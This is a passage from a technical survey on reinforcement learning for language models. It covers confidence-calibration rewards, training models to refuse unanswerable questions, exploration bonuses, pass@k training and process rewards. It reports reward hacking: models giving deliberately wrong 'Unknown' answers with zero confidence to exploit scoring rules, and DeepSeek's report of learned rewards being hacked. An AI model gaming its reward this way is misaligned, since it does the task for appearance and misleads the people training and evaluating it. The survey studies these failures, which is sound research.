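When the expected reward for an honest attempt is negative, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more. With the logarithmic score, this happens whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Reducing the score's weight lowers that threshold but never removes it. If the scoring rule is bounded, a large enough reward for correctness removes the threshold. The doubled Brier score is bounded, but its weight is too great, so a deliberately wrong answer still earns more when the chance of being right is below 50%.

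*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to exploit this. It compared reward schemes on Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The results are most complete for Qwen 2.5 3B, and the table shows that model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some sources removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
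|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the doubled Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This would be expected if the model gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. When the team rewarded only calibration, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset.

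The theory doesn't predict when a model will discover the trick. The doubled Brier score reduced accuracy to nearly zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but barely affected it on BigMath, another mathematics set, even though the model got only about a third of the hardest BigMath questions right. A scheme that gives no reward for deliberate errors can still train a model badly. One such scheme, which combined features of the Brier and logarithmic scores, led to 33% accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded.

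The correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models overall. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence either more or less heavily than underconfidence, and the models' stated confidence generally shifted as intended. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many responses did not follow the required format.

### Whether better calibration costs accuracy

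Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy than Damani and colleagues did. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the confidence-scored reward, it scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 40.0% for a GRPO model that they also asked to state its confidence. On a recent set of coding problems, the confidence-scored model scored 26.7% and the GRPO model 32.0%. But across the five mathematics benchmarks, the average loss was only 0.9 points. The losses came from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and the confidence-scored model did better on the other three benchmarks.

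They explain the tradeoff as a conflict between reinforcing right answers and improving calibration. If a model is overconfident and its more confident responses tend to be right, updates that reinforce right answers also raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. However, their derivation treats the model's accuracy as fixed. Training raises accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, as it did on HotpotQA.

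The remedy gives the answer and the confidence statement separate advantages. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the ordinary reward, and only the confidence statement's tokens receive the calibration reward. The confidence target combines the attempt's own result with its group's success rate. If five of eight attempts are right, for example, the group's part of the target is 0.625. This method gave an average accuracy of 60.8% on the mathematics benchmarks and a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 56.5% and 0.14 for the single combined reward.

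The training algorithm can also make a model's confidence inaccurate, even when the reward encourages accurate confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, using the logarithmic score as the reward. Standard GRPO produced a calibration error of 0.29. Removing the step that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards reduced the error to 0.04, and two other algorithms did equally well.

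Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model predicts 80% in one attempt and 90% in the other. The 90% prediction scores 0.12 more if the event happens and 0.69 less if it doesn't, so the 80% prediction scores about 0.04 more on average. Dividing by the spread of the two scores makes both differences the same size. The 90% prediction then has the higher average, because it scores higher four times in five, and training favors ever more extreme predictions. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulated data, GRPO drove every prediction to the highest or lowest value allowed. Tan and colleagues left out this division, so it can't explain the overconfidence they saw under the correctness-only reward.

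Even without that division, rewarding success can make a model's choices diverge from the true probabilities, as it did in the locked-chest game.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out a necessary fact. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made such questions by altering competition problems, for example by deleting a key condition or replacing specific numbers with "some positive integers". They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Ordinary training on solvable problems reduced refusals in all four models, by more than 80% in some cases. Refusal rates were modest even before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

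The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those.

| Model after training | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on GSM8K, ordinary | Accuracy on GSM8K, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 83% | 79% |
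| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 80% | 80% |

The refusal columns cover 246 altered competition problems that people had checked. The three larger models ended up refusing far more often than they had before any reinforcement learning, so training did more than restore their original refusal rate. The smallest model did not learn to refuse unless at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, which fits the locked-chest result on rare behaviors.

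This remedy is still an outcome reward, but it counts refusing as correct when a problem is unanswerable. A model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for refusing. However, when the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems, about 13% did not qualify as unanswerable, so the training may sometimes have rewarded giving up on a solvable problem.

The training also raised the refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions from 9% to 99% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But all of their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model might have been refusing factual questions whether or not they could be answered.

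In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measured that kind of mistake. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model first on worked examples of refusals, then with GRPO on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. The model earned 0.3 points for refusing an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. It lost a point for refusing a solvable question.

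| Version | Accuracy on solvable questions | Wrongly refused solvable questions | Refused unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No penalty for wrong refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |

Abstain-R1 was ten points less accurate than the version trained only on solvable questions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, the two versions score about the same on solvable questions (34.8 and 35.5 points per hundred questions), and Abstain-R1 scores far higher on unanswerable ones. A simple prompt achieved much of this without training. Showing the original model five examples, one of them unanswerable, raised its refusal rate from 9.4% to 59.2%.

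### Long reasoning about a missing premise

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed one number from each of 582 grade-school word problems and recorded how often models pointed out the gap and declined to answer. Many models that reason at length did this less often than models that don't, although longer reasoning might be expected to help.

| Model | Declined to answer | Average length, complete problem | Average length, number missing |
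|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 212 tokens | 202 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 246 | 219 |
| OpenAI o1 | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 23.7% | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |

The reasoning models often noticed the problem early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. This suggests that they have more trouble committing to a refusal than detecting the problem, as one would expect from training that never rewards a refusal.

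The comparison can't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because the models differ in many other ways and o1 declined more often than any other model in the table. Imitating another model's responses can also teach a model to answer unanswerable questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses declined only 24.6% of the time.

### Overconfidence before RLVR

Researchers had already linked overconfidence to RLHF. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RLHF and less so afterwards. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar change in stated confidence. After preference training, two open models placed most of their confidence ratings near the top of a ten-point scale, while their earlier versions had used more of the scale.

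Leng and colleagues traced part of this to the reward models. When they attached a high confidence rating to one copy of a response and a low rating to another, reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even for responses that people had rejected. A preference reward can therefore directly favor sounding sure, which a right-or-wrong reward does not. When the team retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence only on good responses, calibration improved with little or no loss of accuracy.

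### Frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, and told each model how they would score errors and abstentions. The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was equivalent to three or nine points, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. With a three-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

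The site Live in the Future reports a similar result for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. On a knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the model answered 57% of questions correctly, the highest score at the time. For nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

These tests show that leading models guess too readily, but they can't show how much outcome rewards contribute. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Someone's birthday may appear only once in the training data, and no general pattern would let the model work it out. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but a reward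 that gives no credit for declining doesn't encourage it to do so.

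## Adding exploration while still rewarding only the answer

A right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so fixing overconfidence requires changing what earns a reward. Loss of variety could be easier to fix, because the reward doesn't favor one correct solution over another. Evolution strategies kept coverage in experiments where GRPO lost it, even though both used the same reward. This suggests that much of this loss comes from how training turns rewards into updates.

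Researchers have tried to add exploration by changing the training update while still checking only the final answer. Most of these changes preserve more variety, and some reduce accuracy only slightly. The right choice depends on what the variety is for. A model can explore widely during training and still end up with one reliable method, which suits people who ask once. People who sample many attempts and check them need a model whose output still varies after training.

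### Keeping token entropy high

An entropy bonus adds a small multiple of token entropy to the training objective. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gradient of the entropy is -0.31 for the first token's logit and +0.16 and +0.15 for the others, before multiplying by the bonus's coefficient. The bonus favors less likely tokens in this way at every position, whether they would begin another method or a spelling mistake.

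The coefficient on an entropy bonus is hard to set. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that a coefficient of 0.005 could make the model collapse, while with smaller ones performance could decline as training went on. Jin and colleagues had more success with a bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level.

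*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) tested an entropy bonus on competition mathematics. Compared with ordinary training, the bonus lowered single-attempt accuracy from 22.2% to 20.9% for Gemma 2 9B and from 51.2% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 16 attempts per problem, it raised the share of problems solved by about 1.4 percentage points for each model, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

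DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, instead raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 20% to 28%. This lets the probability of rare tokens rise more in each update and requires no extra computation, but it may not be enough. Chen, Qin and colleagues used DAPO's higher limit, and entropy still settled at a low level under the ordinary reward.

Clip-Cov leaves some high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes in the probabilities of such tokens. Neither method needs more attempts. But keeping entropy high does not necessarily improve the model. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of six training objectives, final entropy did not predict accuracy.

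### Bonuses for rare answers

Song and colleagues reward unfamiliar final answers. They count how often training has produced each answer to each problem, and give an answer seen N times a bonus proportional to 1/√N. The bonus for the fourth appearance is half the bonus for the first, and for the hundredth it is a tenth. Counting is practical because the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average. The update leaves out the answer's tokens, so the model can't simply learn to attach a new number to the same reasoning.

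Models trained with this bonus solved more of their training problems than models trained with GRPO. On test problems, only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved significantly over GRPO, and only when trained on the easier of two datasets. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers hurt performance on new problems. The bonus comes from upper confidence bound (UCB), a rule for bandit tasks, where payoffs are noisy and a rarely tried option is worth trying again. A wrong answer to a math problem will always be wrong, but the bonus keeps rewarding the model for returning to it.

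Two repaired versions subtract a baseline from the bonus, so that familiar answers can receive a penalty. UCB-Mean subtracts the average bonus of the other attempts in the group. An answer seen 25 times has a bonus of 0.2, so it still gains 0.1 if the other attempts all gave answers seen 100 times. UCB-Con instead subtracts a constant, so the bonus doesn't depend on the other attempts. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains until its fourth appearance and loses afterwards, so the answer seen 25 times gets −0.3. Both versions switch off the bonus when every attempt in a group is correct, because otherwise they would push the model away from a correct answer it had found.

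Both methods improved test results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs, and they add little overhead beyond storing the counts. UCB-Con did best in most settings at every number of attempts tested, from 1 to 32. But 32 attempts are too few to show whether the models kept the rare solutions that base models find in hundreds of attempts.

### Exploring during training and varying afterwards

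UCB-Con encourages a model to try many answers over the course of training, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's attempts at any one time will differ. All eight attempts in a group could give the same unfamiliar answer and each earn the largest bonus. In some settings, the final model did no better than one trained with GRPO when both were allowed 8 to 32 attempts.

Song and colleagues therefore tested another method, Batch, which penalizes each attempt according to how many others in its group gave the same answer. Batch has the opposite weakness, since a model could avoid the penalty by giving the same eight different answers in every round.

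The results matched these incentives. Batch solved fewer training problems than UCB-Con but had better final scores when the model had many attempts. On unsolved problems, a group of eight attempts contained 5.4 different answers on average with Batch, 4.9 with UCB-Con and 4.8 with GRPO. On solved problems, all three averaged 2.3. These bonuses depend only on the final answer, so they don't distinguish between two methods that reach the same correct one.

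### Bonuses for unfamiliar reasoning

To reward differences in the reasoning, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally as it processes text. They average these vectors over a response to get a single vector h, then add to its reward a multiple of

hᵀ(λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹h,

where the sum covers every attempt in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose three of four attempts have the same vector and the fourth points in a perpendicular direction. As λ approaches zero, the bonus approaches 1/3 for each of the three and 1 for the fourth. The formula works like a count, except that the model's own representations determine which attempts are alike.

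The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on three mathematics benchmarks. With many attempts, GRPO did worse than the base model, while the new method matched or exceeded the base model, with limited losses when attempts were few. On the 2024 AIME, the new method needed 80 attempts to match GRPO's result with 256. It also produced responses to which the base model assigned lower probability than to GRPO's, which suggests that it did more than reinforce what the base model already tended to write.

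Tuyls and colleagues trained only this one model. On other model families, they instead used the measure to choose a varied subset from a large pool of finished responses. This helped stronger models more and sometimes hurt weak ones. It also didn't help when a high sampling temperature had made the responses less coherent, probably because less coherent text also looks novel. The training bonus needs no additional network, but it has a similar weakness because wrong attempts can receive it.

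*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the bonus only to correct attempts. A separate small model turns each response into a vector, and the bonus is larger when that vector is less similar to those of other responses to the problem. *ExTra* adds the bonus after GRPO calculates the ordinary advantages, so a group of eight correct attempts can still produce an update. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports the focus on correct attempts, because it attributes the loss of variety to the way training reinforces correct responses more when they were already likely.

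On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B trained with GRPO averaged 47.1% with one attempt and 66.4% with 16. The bonus raised these averages to 51.1% and 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. It also improved on GRPO for Nemotron-1.5B, but by much less, 1.0 and 2.6 points. Both models are very small.

### Rewarding a set of attempts

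Pass@k training counts a set of k attempts as a success if at least one of them is correct. Chen, Qin and colleagues' version forms every possible set of k attempts from the group, scores each set, and calculates each attempt's advantage from the sets it belongs to. The table shows the result for groups of eight and k = 4.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt, GRPO | Advantage of a correct attempt, pass@4 training |
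|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0 |

With six correct attempts, every set of four includes at least one, so the reward cannot rise further and produces no update. Training then focuses on harder problems. But all the correct attempts at a problem still share the same advantage, so the method doesn't favor a rare solution over a common one. It protects variety mainly by ending updates on problems the model already solves often, which fits the earlier finding that continued training on solved problems can reduce coverage.

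Walder and Karkhanis derived a similar method and compared it with ordinary training. With k set to 8, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 42.6% to 48.4% for Gemma 2 9B and from 56.8% to 61.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on a single attempt fell by 1.6 and 2.5 points, respectively. An entropy bonus lowered single-attempt accuracy by a similar amount but produced about a quarter of the gain at 16 attempts.

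Chen, Qin and colleagues used pass@k training to prepare Qwen2.5 models for ordinary training, and tested them on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles.

| Training | 7B, 1 attempt | 7B, k attempts | 32B, 1 attempt | 32B, k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

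The large benefit for the 7-billion-parameter model nearly disappeared at 32 billion parameters. On code-breaking puzzles, for example, the smaller model scored 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after both stages, but the larger one reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone. Exploration seems to have helped the smaller model find a method that the larger one found without it, although some of the smaller model's gain may come from the additional stage of training. In a vision-language model from another family, the two-stage recipe beat ordinary training by less than one point with one attempt and by about two points with k attempts.

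Here exploration during training improved accuracy on a single attempt, which is what most users need. Walder and Karkhanis also report gains on both single and multiple attempts when they changed k during training.

Pass@k training need not take more compute than GRPO, because it can reuse the same attempts in many sets. A simpler version that used each attempt in only one set needed 128 attempts per problem to form as many sets as the reusing version formed from 32. Larger values of k slow learning, but a higher learning rate made up for this.

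### Weighting rare successes and failures

Training can also favor rare solutions directly. He, Fried and Welleck's *Rewarding the Unlikely* reduces the reward for correct attempts that the model was already likely to write. Sinha and colleagues' inverse-probability scaling has a similar aim, but it depends on how often an outcome appears in the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* uses the probability of the whole response, so a rare proof can earn more than a common one even if both pass the same check. But that probability also depends on wording, so an unusual phrasing of a familiar proof may earn more too.

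Penalizing failures lowers the probability of wrong responses, which leaves more probability for all other responses without specifying which correct one should gain. It raised coverage in Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiment with failed problems. When Chen, Qin and colleagues instead rewarded between 10% and 50% of wrong attempts as if they were correct, results got worse with both one attempt and many.

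### Aiming for every correct answer

Kruszewski and colleagues train towards the filtered model, meaning the base model with its wrong answers removed. Before subtracting a baseline, they give each attempt a reward of

(p/q)^(1 − α) − 1,

where p is the response's probability under the filtered model and q its probability under the current one. They cap the reward at 10 to keep training stable. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the method favors coverage over accuracy.

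In the five-answer example, candidate B gives three correct answers probabilities of 5%, 5% and 88%, while the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36%. At α = 0.25, the rewards for these answers are 1.8, 4.1 and −0.5, and a wrong answer gets −1. These rewards push the model towards the two correct answers it gave only 5% each. At α = 0.999, every correct answer gets almost exactly zero and a wrong one still gets −1, which is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward minus one.

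The team compared this method with several others on 200 Lean theorems, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write proofs.

| Training | Proved, 1 attempt | Proved, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| Rewarding unlikely successes | 67.7% | 86.0% |
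| Coverage-seeking, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Coverage-seeking, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Coverage-seeking, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO's loss of coverage was avoidable, since several methods improved accuracy while keeping coverage at about the starting level. Rewarding unlikely successes kept most of GRPO's gain in accuracy and lost only half a point of coverage, which is a single theorem. No method in the table had both the highest accuracy and the highest coverage, but the best methods differed by only a few proofs at 256 attempts.

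The comparison also changed group size along with the method. The runs with pass@k training and with rewards for unlikely successes used 32 attempts at each of 16 problems per step, while the others used 4 attempts at each of 128 problems. The coverage-seeking method needs no extra attempts, but it needs the base model's probability for each attempt, as a KL penalty does. All the evidence here comes from one model and one kind of task.

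### More attempts on long agent tasks

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that outcome rewards can be enough to train agents on long tasks, without bonuses or rewards for individual steps. They blame earlier disappointing results on training with too few attempts per task, because the hardest tasks then rarely produce a group containing both successes and failures. They also blame the use of too few tasks, because training then revisits the same ones until the model's behavior narrows.

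Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on just 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and gave a reward of 1 only if the agent's work passed every test. For a task with a 5% success rate, going from 8 attempts to 32 raises the chance of seeing both successes and failures from 34% to 81%, so they used groups of 32 and kept the hardest tasks. To limit how much training narrowed the model's behavior, they made one update per batch and added a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

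Average success rose from 32.4% to 83.2% on the standard test tasks and from 19.7% to 66.1% on a harder set that included unfamiliar apps. The team then retrained the model, changing one setting at a time, and tested each version with a shorter limit on the agent's work.

| Version | Success | Token entropy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% | 0.22 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% | 0.19 |
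| Longer attempts given less weight per token | 74.1% | 0.14 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | 0.09 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | 0.04 |
| 8 attempts per task | 63.1% | 0.16 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | 0.04 |

Partial credit brought no improvement, which supports using a plain outcome reward. The other comparisons are harder to interpret because each rests on one training run. The run without a KL penalty had become unstable by the end, with gradients hundreds of thousands of times larger than in any other run. Making two updates per batch also doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each, so we can't attribute the worse result to outdated attempts alone.

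The run with groups of eight had a quarter as many attempts in total, and Pu and colleagues say the most important missing test is a comparison with equal totals. Their formula gives a reason to doubt that larger groups are inherently better. At a 5% success rate, 32 attempts yield an average of 0.81 mixed groups when kept as one group and 1.35 when split into four groups of eight. Smaller groups also did better in the locked-chest game when the total number of attempts was equal. The experiment therefore supports using more attempts, but doesn't show that they should be in larger groups.

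The run took 259,200 attempts, or 2,880 per task, and about 2,690 hours of GPU time. Similar runs had stalled at around 47% before the team fixed server faults that corrupted the test environment.

The trained agent solved 86.9% of the standard tasks in a single run, while the base model solved 58.9% in at least one of four runs. Pu and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the model could do, but four runs are too few to show this, because base models in the mathematics experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake trained ones.

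The same principles worked for repairing software. With 16 attempts per task, a stronger KL penalty and a small deduction for producing no usable patch, Qwen3.5-9B's success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and the share of bugs fixed at least once in four attempts from 43.8% to 58.0%. The result therefore holds for two kinds of agent task, but both models are from the Qwen family, and a program could check the finished work in both cases.

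## Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Checking only the final answer can't separate sound reasoning from luck, even when training encourages a model to explore. Process rewards address this by scoring the individual steps of a solution. In several experiments, they made models' reasoning more reliable. Whether they preserve variety is much less certain, and some ways of scoring steps would probably reduce it.

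### Where step scores come from

Human labels are the most direct source of feedback on individual steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a model's solution to a school math problem and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The team labeled every step before the mistake correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones incorrect.

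Software can instead estimate a step's value from the model's own success rate. It cuts a solution off after the step, has the model finish it several times, and checks the answers. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the value is 0.75. This needs no annotators, but it measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there, not whether the reasoning so far is correct.

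Applying either method to every step takes a lot of resources, so many teams train a model to predict the labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of scorer. An outcome reward model takes a whole solution and estimates the probability that its final answer is right. A process reward model takes the question and the steps so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is right. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) trained a process reward model on automatically generated labels, which correlated strongly with human ones, and used it to check solutions and to provide rewards in training.

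### One wrong step and a right answer

Suppose seven school classes and 10 teachers are taking a trip in 50-seat buses. Four classes have 23 pupils and three have 21. That makes 165 people, who would fill 3.3 buses, so they need 4. A model writes eight attempts, and six do the arithmetic correctly but round down to 3. Two attempts answer 4, but one of these contains an addition error in its third step. The error gives 3.1 buses instead of 3.3, which doesn't affect the answer because both round up to 4.

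The table shows how strongly four kinds of reward reinforce each step of the attempt with the error. The last column uses a different scale.

| Step | Outcome reward | Each step judged separately | Everything after a mistake judged wrong | Success rate of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 23 = 92 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 2. 3 × 21 = 63 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 3. 92 + 63 = 145 (wrong) | +1.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
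| 4. 145 + 10 = 155 | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. 155 / 50 = 3.1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. So they need 4 buses | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 | +1.50 |

The outcome reward reinforces the addition error as strongly as the sound steps. The next two columns use a rule from *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026). Only the sound steps keep their advantage in a correct attempt, and only the unsound steps keep theirs in a wrong one. An attempt that calculates 3.3 and then rounds down therefore loses probability only at the rounding step. The rule stops reinforcing the addition error in the correct attempt but doesn't discourage it. If the labels also count everything after the error as wrong, rounding up isn't reinforced either, although most of the other attempts got that step wrong.

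The last column uses a formula from TreeRL, an earlier method that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention as a Compass*, build on. A step's advantage is

[(V − V at the start) + (V − V before the step)] / √n,

where V is the success rate after the step and n is the number of complete attempts that pass through it. In this example, the model rounds up a quarter of the time whatever total it has reached. V therefore stays at 0.25 until the last step raises it to 1, and rounding up gets all the credit. The addition error goes unnoticed because it doesn't change the answer.

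Process rewards also differ in whether they help when all the attempts at a problem are correct or all are wrong. FaithRL's rule doesn't help, because it multiplies advantages that are already zero. A step score added to the reward can still rank eight wrong attempts. Continuations sometimes help too. Liu and colleagues found that when all of a model's initial attempts at a problem were correct, the continuations were also all correct in 70–80% of cases. The remaining cases still produced an update.

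### What the first studies found

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process rewards on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. For reinforcement learning, they repeatedly sampled many solutions, selected good ones, and trained the model to imitate them. With the step scorer, they sampled 96 candidates for each next step and kept the highest-scoring one. In testing, they also used a scorer to help choose each final solution from 96 samples.

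| Training | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome-trained scorer only | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitating human solutions only | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then final-answer rewards | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

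The difference between error rates of 12.4% and 3.8% is often cited as evidence for step rewards, but it is not clear evidence because the model with 3.8% had also imitated human solutions, and imitation without any reinforcement learning already achieved 4.4%. A scorer trained only on final answers also did as well as the step scorer. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. The error rates are also imprecise. The 12.4% would be 22.8% if a mistake counted when either annotator found it, and 2.1% if both had to find it.

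Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more step labels at OpenAI, about 800,000 for 75,000 solutions. They trained a step scorer from GPT-4's base model and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. They then tested methods for choosing among 100 attempts at each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The step scorer's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for the most common answer. The two scorers had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

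Lightman and colleagues showed that step scorers are good at choosing among many attempts, which is useful only if the attempts differ. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on these scores, so their result doesn't show how such training would affect the variety of its attempts.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and abandoned them for reasons listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether it is correct. DeepSeek also concluded that a trained step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. It drew these lessons from a failed attempt, not a controlled comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* does describe reward hacking with a different learned reward, for helpfulness. Flaws in that reward model let responses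 score well while performance on complex reasoning got worse.

### A model that kept several routes

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured variety directly. They trained a tiny one-layer model to find routes through a network of 100 points. Given a starting point and a target, the model wrote the points along a route. Before reinforcement learning, it had learned to imitate ten random routes for each training pair.

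The model was first trained with policy gradient, the basic method behind GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a valid route and no KL penalty. It became 100% accurate on its training pairs, but the number of different correct routes in 100 samples kept falling until the model gave only one route per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs also declined.

They then used Q-learning, which trains a model to predict how much reward can follow each possible move. Training adjusts each prediction towards the immediate reward plus the highest prediction available at the next point. The process reward was +1 for reaching the target and −1 for using a connection that didn't exist.

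Under idealized conditions, Wang and colleagues prove that every valid move on the way to the target ends up with a score of 1. A direct move to the target scores 1 if the connection exists and 0 if it doesn't, and all other moves score 0 or −1. Valid moves therefore end up with equal scores, even if the model used to choose some much more often than others. In the experiment, this version was about as accurate as policy gradient on the training pairs, did much better on new ones, and kept a variety of routes.

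Accuracy fell almost to zero under Q-learning with an outcome reward. The reward for reaching the target depended on whether the whole route was valid, so it didn't show which move had been wrong, and the scores for nearly all moves towards a target converged to the same number. The model had lost the ability to find routes, which is a different failure from settling on one.

The variety in these experiments seems to come from Q-learning, which gives equally good moves equal scores. Q-learning needed process rewards to work, but Wang and colleagues didn't add them to policy gradient, so the experiments don't show whether process rewards preserve variety on their own. Those rewards probably wouldn't have prevented the collapse, because every valid route would still earn the same total. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues described could then favor whichever route the model already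 used most.

Even then, variety depends on how the model samples its moves. If ten of 100 moves are valid and score 1, and the rest score 0, ordinary sampling picks a valid move only 23% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.1 raises this to 99.96% and keeps the ten valid moves equally likely. Wang and colleagues compared the methods at different temperatures and found that Q-learning with process rewards still preserved variety.

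### Placing credit more precisely

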